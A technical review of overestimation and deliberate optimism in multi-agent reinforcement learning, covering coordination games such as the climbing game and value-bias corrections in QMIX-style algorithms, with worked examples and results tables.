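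Their simulation placed 40,000 players on a grid. In each round, every player either contributed to five overlapping groups or contributed nothing. The simulation multiplied each group's contributions by a factor r and divided the result equally among the group's five members. Contributing also improved a player's reputation, which could add to its payoff. Each player's state was its own previous choice, so the target contained a discounted maximum. The learning rate was a high 0.8, and players explored with probability 0.02.

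When reputations could change, players using Double Q-learning contributed more often than those using Q-learning over the last 500 of 10,000 rounds. The difference was clearest when r was below 3 and negligible when r was high. When reputations were fixed, players using Q-learning sometimes contributed slightly more often.

These results don't show which algorithm was better at finding best responses, because contributing is not always the best response. If we leave reputation aside and assume it is the same for all players, the payoff formula makes contributing worthwhile at r above about 2.8 when the other four group members contribute. If none of them do, r must exceed 5. Xie and Szolnoki recorded how often players contributed, but not how often contributing was the best response to what their neighbours were doing.

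The two algorithms also differed in how players chose their actions. A Double Q-learning player took the action with the highest value in either of its two tables, so an overestimate in either one could decide its choice. This rule makes the player more optimistic when it acts than one that averages its tables, even though its targets contain less upward bias. The extra contributions could have come from this rule, from the slower learning of each table or from the reduced bias in the targets.

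## Deliberate optimism in cooperative games

Several algorithms for cooperative teams deliberately raise agents' value estimates, which helps the agents find better joint actions. These algorithms apply to games in which all agents receive the same reward but can't see what the others choose. A good action can then receive a low reward simply because a partner hasn't yet learned to choose the matching action. Maximisation bias also raises value estimates, but it doesn't specifically raise the value of the action that an agent should retry.

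### The climbing game

In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b | Agent 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, if both choose a. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing b, which gives a reward of 7. Both choosing c gives 5 but isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to b.

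Early in learning, the agents choose more or less at random, so each Q-value moves towards the action's average reward over the partner's three choices.

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| b | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents therefore turn to c. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat explain in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that c is tempting because it never leads to a penalty, whatever the partner does.

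This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) describe it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because its actions do better when their partners choose arbitrarily.

Whether the agents move on from c depends on how much they explore. Suppose agent 2 settles on c but picks an action at random with probability ε. Agent 1 then earns more from b than from c only if ε is below 0.12, since otherwise the occasional −30 outweighs the extra 1. Once agent 1 has switched, agent 2 gains by following it to b only if agent 1's ε is below about 0.08. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, where exploration gradually decreased, the agents began with c, moved to the equilibrium worth 7 and stayed there. An agent that tries a from there receives −30 unless its partner also leaves b in the same round, and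 it earns 11 only if the partner also tries a.

Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. Two are not enough when the reward is shared and partners choose at random. Suppose the reward is M at the better equilibrium, N at the worse one, and x and y at the two mismatches. Agent 1 prefers the worse option if M + x < N + y, and agent 2 does if M + y < N + x. Adding these inequalities gives M < N, which contradicts M being the better reward. This limit does not apply to the stag hunt because the hunters' rewards differ. With a random partner, the average reward is 2.5 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare.

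The penalties need not be as large as in the climbing game. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with three actions in which the reward is 3 if both agents choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than two fifths of the time, but a random partner chooses it one third of the time.

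Adding actions makes coordination harder. *Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) describes two hunters who must try to catch their prey at the same moment. If each hunter has four actions and the partner acts randomly, trying to catch the prey looks worse than doing nothing when the penalty for a lone attempt is more than half the reward for a catch. With six actions, this happens when the penalty is more than a quarter of the reward.

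### Distributed Q-learning

*An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) introduced the simplest form of optimistic updating, a rule under which values never decrease.

1. All values start at the lowest possible reward.
2. The agent follows its current policy, with some random exploration.
3. After each step, it computes the usual Q-learning target.
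4. If the target is above the old value, it replaces that value. Otherwise the value stays the same.
5. The agent changes its policy only when its current choice no longer has the highest value.

In the climbing game, the target is just the reward, so an action's value is the highest reward it has earned so far. The table shows a possible sequence of rounds, with each agent's values listed in the order a, b, c.

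| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2's choice | Reward | Agent 1's values | Agent 2's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 5 | −30, −30, 5 | −30, −30, 5 |
| b (exploring) | c | 6 | −30, 6, 5 | −30, −30, 6 |
| b | b (exploring) | 7 | −30, 7, 5 | −30, 7, 6 |
| a (exploring) | b | −30 | −30, 7, 5 | −30, 7, 6 |
| a (exploring) | a (exploring) | 11 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |

Once both agents have tried a together and received 11, they choose a from then on. If each explores with probability 0.1, they try a together by chance about once in 900 rounds. An ordinary Q-learner would average that single 11 with every −30 it had received for trying a.

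The fifth step matters when several joint actions are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. If one chooses a and the other c, they receive a penalty k, and all other combinations give 0. Both a and c end up with a value of 10, so agents that broke the tie at random would often choose different actions. With distributed Q-learning, both agents keep whichever pair first earns them 10, because no pair they try later earns more.

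Lauer and Riedmiller proved that distributed Q-learning finds an optimal joint policy if all agents share a reward, rewards and transitions are deterministic, and the agents explore enough to discover the best joint action. In a one-state game, this works because once the agents have tried every combination of actions, the value of each action equals the highest reward it can get with any choice by the partner.

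If rewards are random, the rule overestimates any action that has had a lucky reward. In a version of the climbing game, the reward when both agents choose b is either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, so both choosing a remains best. But after a single reward of 14, both agents value b at 14 permanently and prefer it to a, whose reward is never more than 11. After five rounds in which both choose b, there is a 97% chance that they have received a 14 at least once.

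### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Matignon and colleagues proposed hysteretic Q-learning in 2007 as a less extreme rule. The agent computes the usual target and moves the old value towards it at rate α if the target is higher, or at a smaller rate β if it is lower. If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning.

Against a random partner, an action's value settles roughly where the upward and downward steps balance. For agent 1 in the original climbing game, with α = 0.1, this gives:

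| Action | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | −1.6 | 6.7 |
| b | −5.7 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| c | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

With β = 0.01, a looks best to both agents even though their partners are still choosing at random. But such a small β also makes the agents overvalue lucky payoffs. If both always choose b in the version that pays 14 or 0, the value of b averages 14α/(α + β). This is 12.7 for β = 0.01, above the 11 that a could earn, and 9.3 for β = 0.05. The designer therefore has to weigh both problems when choosing β.

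Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, instead reduces optimism over time. Each action has a temperature that falls whenever the agent takes that action. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most outcomes that would lower the action's value. As the temperature falls, the agent counts more of these outcomes, until it is learning an ordinary average. The reasoning is that early bad outcomes mostly come from partners who are still exploring, whereas later ones are more informative.

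Suppose two lenient learners have seen rewards of 11 from a and 14 from b, and settle on b. As they keep choosing b, its temperature falls, they begin to include its zero rewards in their estimates, and its value drops towards 7. They have rarely tried a, so it still has a high temperature and a value of 11, and they return to it once b's value falls below 11. If one agent switches first, both receive −30. The agent that switched ignores this outcome, while its partner lowers its value for b and soon switches too.

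In this example, optimism does bring agents back to an abandoned action, as the argument for overestimation requires. But the value of action *a* stayed high because the agents ignored its bad outcomes, and maximisation bias doesn't make agents do that.

The original lenient algorithm worked only in one-state games and was hard to tune. Wei and Luke extended it to games with several states and compared it with other algorithms for independent learners. Their version was among the best performers more often than any other algorithm, and usually needed tuning of at most one setting.

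### How often these rules find the best joint action

Matignon and colleagues also tested recursive FMQ, an algorithm for one-state games designed to distinguish luck from partners' mistakes. For each action, the agent tracks the highest reward, the average reward and the fraction F of tries that earn the highest reward. It values the action at F times the highest reward plus (1 − F) times the average. If both agents keep choosing a in the game where b pays 14 or 0, they earn 11 every round, so the value of a is 11. If they keep choosing b, they earn 14 about half the time, so F is about 0.5 and the value of b is about 10.5.

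The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents ended on the best joint action. The researchers tuned exploration separately for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, both b pays 14 or 0 | Climbing game, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 97% | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
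| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Q-learning's success rate in the penalty game depended on how exploration decreased over time, ranging from 0% to 96.6% across seven schedules. With a suitable schedule, it also solved a deterministic penalty game with up to five agents in every trial, so optimism isn't always necessary. With four agents and random rewards, however, it succeeded in 6% of trials, compared with 0% for distributed Q-learning, 14% for hysteretic Q-learning and 92% for recursive FMQ.

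These are all one-state games, so they can't show the effect of maximisation bias. Matignon and colleagues also used Boutilier's game, which has several states, and the targets contained a maximum discounted by 0.9. One agent first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a route to a state where both agents must pick the same action. Matching there gives a larger reward than the safe route, but a mismatch brings a penalty of 100. Q-learning found the best outcome in 6% of 200 trials, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found it in all of them. When the reward for the safe route was 14 or 0 at random, the success rates were 12% for Q-learning, 0% for distributed Q-learning and 39% for hysteretic Q-learning.

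In Boutilier's game, maximisation bias is too small to offset the average loss from taking the risky route while the partner is choosing at random. The game should favour the bias, since this route leads to a state with two options whose rewards then vary greatly. But the learning rate was 0.1, so the maximum of two equally good options is too high by only about 0.13 times the standard deviation of their rewards. Here that is about 7, while each option loses about 45 on average. The experiment did not include Double Q-learning, so it can't show whether removing the bias would have lowered the 6% success rate further.

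Optimistic rules did not always perform best in larger tasks. Matignon and colleagues had two hunters chase a randomly moving prey across a grid, with a penalty of 50 for collisions and unsupported attacks. Hysteretic Q-learning reached around 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed Q-learning around 25. Ordinary Q-learning made the fewest captures but received the fewest penalties. When four hunters had only coarse information about each other's positions, ordinary Q-learners eventually learned to coordinate somewhat, but distributed Q-learners did not.

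### Why the two maxima have different effects

In a deterministic one-state game, distributed Q-learning values an action by the highest reward it can earn with any choice by the partner. Let r(a, b) be the reward when the agent chooses a and its partner chooses b. The agent then selects an action with the value

max_a max_b r(a, b)

This is the largest reward in the whole table, so the action must belong to a best joint action.

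The same reasoning applies to games with several states. Zhu and colleagues describe it using ideal transitions, the moves to new states that would occur if the partners always responded to the agent's action in the best way for the team. They cite a proof by Jiang and Lu that if all agents learn from ideal transitions, the value of each agent's best action equals the value of the best joint policy. In practice, the agents must approximate these transitions because their partners are still learning.

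Unlike deliberate optimism, maximisation bias comes from taking a maximum over the agent's own noisy estimates, whose errors give no information about what a partner could do. In the climbing game, replacing agent 1's average reward for each action with the best possible reward raises the value of a by 17.3, b by 12.7 and c by 3.3, so a ranks highest. If the agent instead treats the game as a single state that leads back to itself, any overestimate of the discounted maximum eventually raises all three values equally, so c still ranks highest.

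Noise would not reliably favour the right action in a longer game, even though a has the most variable rewards. Against a random partner, their standard deviation is 17.3, compared with 2.4 for c. If the reward for both agents choosing a were 3 instead of 11, the standard deviation would still be 14.9. Maximisation bias would therefore be almost as large as before if these rewards came from a later state with several similar options. But a would no longer be worth coordinating on, and distributed Q-learning would lower its value from 11 to 3, ranking it below c.

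Optimistic updating depends on noise when rewards are random, as in the game that pays 14 or 0. It can also preserve estimation errors in games with several states, because a rule that keeps the highest past target also keeps any overestimate in it. Dam warns that past maximum estimates do not necessarily reflect true optimal values, and Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* that optimism can worsen overestimation in neural networks.

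### The best joint action may not be a best response

The success rates above measure how often a team found its best joint action, not whether each agent found its best response. If both agents choose b in the climbing game, each is playing a best response, although they earn 7 instead of 11. In Boutilier's game and the penalty games with more than two agents, Matignon and colleagues found that teams that missed the best outcome always ended at another equilibrium. Their agents had therefore found best responses to one another without optimism.

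Optimism can lead an agent away from its best response. Suppose agent 2 always prefers b but explores with probability 0.1. If both agents try a in the same round, a distributed Q-learner will value a at 11 from then on and keep choosing it. On average, it will earn −27.6, whereas choosing b would earn 5.7.

If agent 2 is also learning, this persistence may help, because agent 2's best response to a is a. Whether it helps depends on how agent 2 learns. Wei and Luke cite work by Sullivan and colleagues in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with partners of their own kind but struggled with partners that used entirely different algorithms.

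Claus and Boutilier tested a way to combine optimism with attention to what the partner does. Their agents could see each other's actions and learned a value for every joint action. In the penalty game with k = −10, agents that ranked their actions only by the best possible reward did badly, because actions a and c could both earn 10 and neither agent considered which one its partner was likely to choose. When the agents weighted this reward by the estimated probability that the partner would make the matching choice, they reached a best outcome every time. Agents that gave equal weight to the best possible reward and the expected reward also reached one every time, and they earned more while learning.

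### Optimism as risk-seeking

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of optimism that covers the whole range between an average and a maximum. In a one-state game, an agent following this approach ranks its actions by

(1/λ) ln E[ e^(λr) ]

E averages over the partner's choices, and λ sets the degree of optimism. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight. As λ approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary average, and as λ grows, it approaches the highest possible reward. The table shows the results for agent 1 in the climbing game with a random partner.

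| λ | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | −0.29 | −0.05 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 2.59 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 6.03 | 4.50 | 2.26 |
| Very large (maximum) | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Agent 1 prefers a when λ is 0.1. Agent 2 still prefers c at that setting because c earns it more on average, but both agents prefer a when λ is 0.2.

The formula can also be interpreted as optimism about the partner's behaviour. It equals the value under the most favourable change in the partner's choices, minus a penalty for how far that change departs from the partner's current behaviour. A small λ makes the penalty large, so the agent assumes only slight improvements in the partner's choices.

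In Zhang and colleagues' full method, the imagined changes cover the whole team's behaviour, and the optimism disappears once all agents follow deterministic policies, leaving the ordinary values of those policies. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the deterministic policies their learning method can settle on are exactly the Nash equilibria. The agents can therefore still end up both choosing b in the climbing game, so this form of optimism can influence which equilibrium they reach but doesn't guarantee the best one.

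Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a grid in which two agents each move along a ring of four positions. The shared reward is highest when both are at position 2, but they receive −10 if one moves to a neighbouring position. They earn less when both stay at position 4, but a partner's deviation does less harm there. Agents that maximised ordinary expected reward spent most of their time at position 4, whereas the optimistic agents spent most of theirs at position 2. The values were computed exactly, so the result shows the effect of optimism without any estimation noise.

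In a second test, two agents learned from samples to keep a ball centred on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version scored 169.2 on average, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of Q-learning's scores, which was 4.1, but the optimistic version was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

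Risk aversion instead favours safe actions. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies populations of agents that evaluate actions with a similar formula. If action A's worst payoff is higher than anything action B can earn against A, sufficiently risk-averse agents will prefer A even when slightly fewer than half of the population choose it.

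A team that reaches the better equilibrium may also lose more when a partner makes mistakes. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports results from a longer version of the stag hunt. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. Adding noise to one partner's behaviour sharply reduced the stag hunters' return, but the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

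### Which equilibrium survives persistent exploration

Agents that never stop exploring will occasionally leave any equilibrium, so the long-run outcome depends on how easily mistakes move them out of each one. Garrido-Merchán calculates this for the stag hunt under log-linear learning. At each step, one agent chooses again by Boltzmann exploration, based on what each action would earn against the partner's current action. The inverse temperature controls how reliably the agent chooses the better action.

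| Inverse temperature | Time both hunt stag | Time both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

When both agents hunt stag, one that switches to hare by mistake loses only 1, because it gets 3 instead of 4. When both hunt hare, one that switches to stag by mistake loses 2. Mistaken switches away from hare are therefore less likely than mistaken switches away from stag, and the difference in likelihood grows as the agents become more reliable. More data or a larger network would not change this. Garrido-Merchán argues that the agents need a way to select the better equilibrium, such as optimistic initial values, hysteretic updates or leniency.

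The stability conditions in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) allow the same comparison of margins for Q-learners with epsilon-greedy exploration. With ε = 0.1 in this stag hunt, stag is better by 0.85 if the partner prefers stag, and hare is better by 1.85 if the partner prefers hare. Both equilibria are stable, but hare has the larger margin. However, exploration doesn't always favour the less rewarding equilibrium. In another stag hunt from the same work, mutual cooperation pays 8, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner earns 0. The margin in that game is 5.65 for cooperation and 0.65 for defection.

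Log-linear learning also gives a different result when the agents share one reward. At an inverse temperature of 1, agents in the climbing game would spend about 97% of their time on the joint action with a reward of 11, and even more at higher inverse temperatures. A mistaken switch lowers an agent's reward by exactly as much as the team's, so the best joint action is the one agents are least likely to leave in the long run.

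Independent Q-learners don't get this benefit automatically. A log-linear learner uses the payoff each action would earn against its partner's current action, while a Q-learner averages payoffs over its partner's recent actions, including exploratory ones. Even log-linear learners may take a very long time to move from the equilibrium worth 7 to the one worth 11, because they must first pass through a joint action worth 0 or less. Such moves become exponentially rarer as the agents choose their best actions more reliably.

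Optimistic updating is one way to shorten this search, but other kinds of exploration can work too. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) cites a result that Q-learning combined with exploration over whole policies can reach the team optimum in games with several states where the agents share interests.

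## Overestimation in teams trained with neural networks

Tasks too large for a table of Q-values require neural networks, whose errors can add maximisation bias to any optimism the designer intended. Most research on this problem concerns teams that share a reward, and the algorithms that train them often take a maximum over joint actions. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the severe overestimation in these methods partly to the huge number of joint actions.

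### Why larger teams can have more bias

If each of N agents has |A| actions, the team has |A|ᴺ joint actions. The bound in *QSIM* states that the largest estimate exceeds the largest true value on average by at most

σ √(2 ln |A|ᴺ) = σ √(2N ln |A|)

σ is the standard deviation of the error in each joint action's estimate. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, and its proof considers the worst case, in which all joint actions have the same true value. The table applies the theorem to agents with five actions each. The last column gives the average bias itself under the same assumptions.

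| Agents | Joint actions | Upper bound | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2.54σ | 1.97σ |
| 8 | 390,625 | 5.07σ | about 4.7σ |

Quadrupling the number of agents doubles the bound, although the number of joint actions rises more than 15,000-fold. The bound also holds when the errors are correlated, because the proof replaces the maximum with a sum over all joint actions, a step that doesn't require independent errors. But correlation can make the bias much smaller, and if every estimate had the same error, the bias would be zero.

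When errors can't exceed a fixed size, however, overestimation levels off as agents are added. In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021), Pan, Rashid and colleagues gave an example in which every joint action is worth 0.5 and the estimates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With five actions per agent, the largest estimate is on average 0.33 too high for one agent, 0.46 for two and almost exactly 0.5 for eight.

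The square root in the bound also assumes that σ stays the same as the team grows. Many algorithms compute the team's value from the agents' individual values, so each new agent adds its own errors. Suppose the team's value is the sum of the agents' values, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The best joint action combines every agent's best action, so the individual biases add up. With five actions each, the bias is 2.3s for two agents and 9.3s for eight.

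*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result by Gan and colleagues. If each agent's maximum is too high by b on average, and raising one agent's value by 1 raises the team's value by at least l and at most L, then the team's value is too high by between lNb and LNb. This linear growth is consistent with the square-root bound, because the error in a sum of N individual values has a standard deviation of s√N, and substituting this for σ makes the bound proportional to N as well.

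### How QMIX combines individual values

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, is one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. Each agent has a network that estimates the values of its actions, and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value. Training is centralized, so the mixing network can use the state of the whole environment. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

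An older method, VDN, adds the individual values together. A two-step game in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this can fail. Agent A first chooses between a safe state and a risky one. In the safe state, the team earns 7 whatever the agents do. In the risky state, it earns 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest sum of individual values gives the best combination a value of 6.5, so Agent A chooses the safe state. This underestimate would remain even without noise, because no sum of individual values can match all four rewards.

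QMIX can represent this game because its mixing network is non-linear. The mixing weights can't be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's value. Each agent can then find its part of the best joint action by choosing its own highest-valued action. Eight agents with five actions each compare 40 individual values instead of 390,625 joint ones.

### How QMIX's estimates grow without limit

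Pan and colleagues trained QMIX on a task in which three predators must surround a faster prey. The prey had already learned to escape and did not change during the experiment. QMIX's value estimates kept growing with no sign of levelling off, and the predators' performance collapsed.

This happened although the implementation already used Double DQN. Clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two estimates, didn't solve the problem either. When Pan and colleagues applied it to the individual values, those values rose more slowly, but the mixing network's slopes continued to increase. A slope is how much the team's value rises when an agent's value rises by 1. A penalty on large slopes kept them small early in training, but then the individual values grew instead. Combining the two corrections also failed.

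A calculation by Yang and colleagues explains why the slopes matter. Suppose the estimates are correct but the target is too high by Δ. One training step at learning rate α raises each agent's value by 2αΔ times that agent's slope. The mixing network multiplies this increase by the slope again, so the team's value rises by approximately

2αΔ × (sum of the squared slopes)

With three agents, a learning rate of 0.01 and slopes of 1, the team's value rises by 6% of the target's error. With slopes of 5, it rises by 150%, which takes it above a target that was already too high. The next target can then be higher still. The same formula would also amplify the error in a target that was too low, so the upward bias comes from the maximum rather than the mixing network.

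### Pan and colleagues' remedy

Pan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for the squared difference between the team's estimated value and the discounted reward the team went on to collect. They also replaced the maximum in the target with a softmax, a weighted average in which a joint action valued at Q has a weight proportional to e^(βQ). A large β brings this average close to the maximum, while β = 0 gives the plain average. For two joint actions valued at 20 and 10, a β of 0.05 gives a weighted average of 16.2.

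A softmax over every joint action would take too long to compute, so the algorithm uses only the joint action with the highest estimated value and those that differ from it in one agent's action. With eight agents and five actions each, that leaves 33 joint actions. This shortcut also performed better than a full softmax, probably because most joint actions are so rare in the data that their value estimates are unreliable.

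The penalty and the softmax together have the same effect as training with a higher learning rate on the target

[ r + γ × softmax + λR ] / (1 + λ)

where R is the reward actually collected and λ is the strength of the penalty. An error in the next state's value now passes back multiplied by γ/(1 + λ) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.9. If every step added the same error c to the next state's value, the total in an endless task would settle at 9c instead of 99c.

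The resulting algorithm, RES-QMIX, performed best on three of four small tasks with moving agents and matched the best methods on the fourth. It also outperformed QMIX on all four StarCraft battle maps that Pan and colleagues tried. When they removed one component at a time in the predator task, they found that the penalty was essential for stability and that the softmax made learning more efficient. The penalty's strength needed tuning, because performance still collapsed when the penalty was too weak, and the team learned slowly when it was too strong.

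### Taking the minimum of several estimates

*Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann, Osa and colleagues, 2019) adapts clipped double Q-learning to several agents. It builds on MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent's critic receives all agents' actions as input during training. The resulting method, MATD3, gives each agent two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target.

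In a task where agents had to spread out over several landmarks, MADDPG tended to overestimate values, especially early in training. Not every run overestimated, but those that did ended up performing much worse. MATD3 underestimated values and earned more reward. Ackermann and colleagues found no significant difference in relative overestimation between teams of different sizes. This may be because MADDPG's actors each adjust their own action and the algorithm never takes a maximum over all joint actions.

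Ackermann and colleagues argue that underestimation is the safer error because an agent becomes less likely to choose an undervalued action, so the error doesn't spread to other estimates. But avoiding the action also makes the underestimate slow to correct.

MATD3 outperformed MADDPG in five of six tasks. In the sixth, a team had to send messages that an adversary was learning to decode, and the team did well by changing its code quickly. MATD3 updates its actors less often than MADDPG, and when Ackermann and colleagues varied the delay, less frequent updates made the adversary better at decoding the messages. They therefore attribute MATD3's worse result to the delay. The experiment doesn't show that lower value estimates contributed, so it doesn't support the idea that overestimation helps an agent keep up with an opponent.

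DEMAR, a dual-ensemble method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes minimums at two levels. Each agent has several value networks, and the team has several mixing networks.

1. It draws a random subset of each agent's networks and takes the lowest estimate for each action.
2. Each agent selects the action with the highest of these minimums.
3. A random subset of the mixing networks combines the selected values, and the target uses the lowest result.

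Larger subsets lower the target and can turn overestimation into underestimation, as more tables do in Maxmin Q-learning. DEMAR also penalises large mixing weights, because lower targets alone don't stop the slopes from growing.

On three of the small tasks with moving agents, DEMAR was the only method tested that learned stably every time. QMIX failed on all three. DEMAR was also the only stable method on all four maps in a noisy version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. On a map with five marines against six, DEMAR's ensembles and penalty prevented severe overestimation only when used together. The comparison included a version of QMIX with Pan and colleagues' softmax but without their penalty on deviations from actual rewards, so it doesn't show whether DEMAR improves on their complete method.

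### Averaging over similar actions

*QSIM* also considers the apparently best joint action and those that differ from it by one agent's choice. It gives more weight to actions with effects similar to the best-looking one's, whereas a softmax gives the most weight to the highest estimates, which may be high only because of errors. A network learns a numerical description of each action by predicting what the agents will observe next. QSIM measures similarity by comparing the description of an agent's best-looking action with that of each alternative.

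The table shows the median percentage of battles won over five training runs on five of the eight SMAC maps.

| Map | QMIX | RES | QSIM with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 97.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 76.0 | 16.5 | 97.9 |
| MMM2 (very hard) | 38.3 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (very hard) | 15.0 | 0.4 | 57.1 |

QSIM had the highest win rate on every map except the last, where a competing method, RIIT, won 65.6% of games. QSIM's value estimates were also closer than QMIX's to the rewards the teams collected. Weighting all the neighbouring joint actions equally improved on QMIX, and weighting them by similarity improved the results further.

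The advantage was smaller on SMACv2, which randomises the types and starting positions of the units. *QSIM* attributes this to similarity being harder to learn when the same action can have very different effects from one battle to the next.

These averages reduce bias by lowering the target, but they can also remove a correct preference for coordination. Suppose the networks have learned the two-step game perfectly. In the risky state, the best joint action is worth 8 and each combination in which one agent deviates is worth 1. With the β of 0.05 that Pan and colleagues used in their small tasks, the softmax of these values is only 3.9. The safe state is worth 7, so agent A chooses it and the team gets 7 instead of 8. Agent A would choose the risky state only if β were above about 0.36.

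QSIM can avoid this mistake if it learns that the two actions have different effects. With QSIM's default settings, the risky state's value stays above 7 as long as the similarity between the actions is below about 0.40, where identical actions score 1. If the actions look identical, the value falls to 4.5. *QSIM* proves that its target is never above the ordinary one, but this doesn't guarantee that the target is closer to the true value.

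### Lenient rewards with a weighted double estimator

Some algorithms are designed to correct the bias while remaining optimistic about partners, rather than only lowering value estimates. In *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments*, Zheng, Hao and Zhang (2018) did this by treating the immediate reward and the value of the next state differently in WDDQN, their algorithm for training independent learners.

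Like ADDQ, WDDQN values the next state with a weighted average of the Q-learning and Double Q-learning estimates. A separate network learns the average immediate reward but, like a lenient learner, ignores many lower-than-expected rewards early in training. The agent can therefore disregard a partner's mistake without relying on an inflated estimate of the next state's value.

Zheng and colleagues tested WDDQN on a grid where two agents had to enter a goal together. One goal gave a reward of 80. The other gave 10 in the first version of the game. In the second version, it gave 100 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise, an average of 46. The penalty for failing to coordinate was 1.

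In the first version, the agents did not learn to cooperate with the weighted double estimator alone. With the lenient reward network added, they found the goal worth 80, and they found it sooner when the algorithm also replayed experience from near the end of an episode more often. In the second version, WDDQN was more likely to reach the better goal than lenient Q-learning, which tended to end up with an average reward of 46. Both algorithms did better than Double DQN.

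The first result supports the view that leniency is needed too, since correcting the bias was not enough. But Zheng and colleagues didn't combine the lenient reward network with an ordinary maximum, so their experiments don't show whether maximisation bias would have helped or harmed agents that were already lenient.

### MaxMax Q-learning

MaxMax Q-learning, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, expresses optimism through the next state. Each agent learns the range of states that might follow its action, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each coordinate. This range is wide partly because partners can respond in different ways. The agent samples states from it, usually 15, and adds the state that actually followed. Its target is

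max_s′ [ R(s, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

where R is a learned estimate of the reward. The outer maximum selects the most promising next state, as if the partners had cooperated, and the inner one selects the agent's own best action there.

The table compares the method with independent DDPG learners, with and without hysteretic updates. It shows average returns over eight runs, so less negative numbers are better.

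| Task | MaxMax Q-learning | Hysteretic DDPG | Ordinary DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target together, penalty of 0.2 for arriving alone | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
| The same task, penalty of 0.5 | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |
| Catch a prey together | −35.3 | −49.4 | −56.6 |
| Move to the centre, two agents | 19.6 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Move to the centre, five agents | 20.4 | 16.0 | 13.9 |

MaxMax Q-learning's advantage was greatest when lone attempts were penalised, which is when relative overgeneralisation is most likely. With the usual rewards for reaching targets and no special penalty, it learned slightly more slowly than the other two methods but reached a similar level of performance.

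The outer maximum could introduce more maximisation bias, because it selects among states whose values are also noisy estimates. Some sampled states may be impossible, since the agent learns the range of each coordinate separately. Zhu and colleagues report higher returns, but they don't compare the learned values with the rewards that followed, so the size of this error is unknown.

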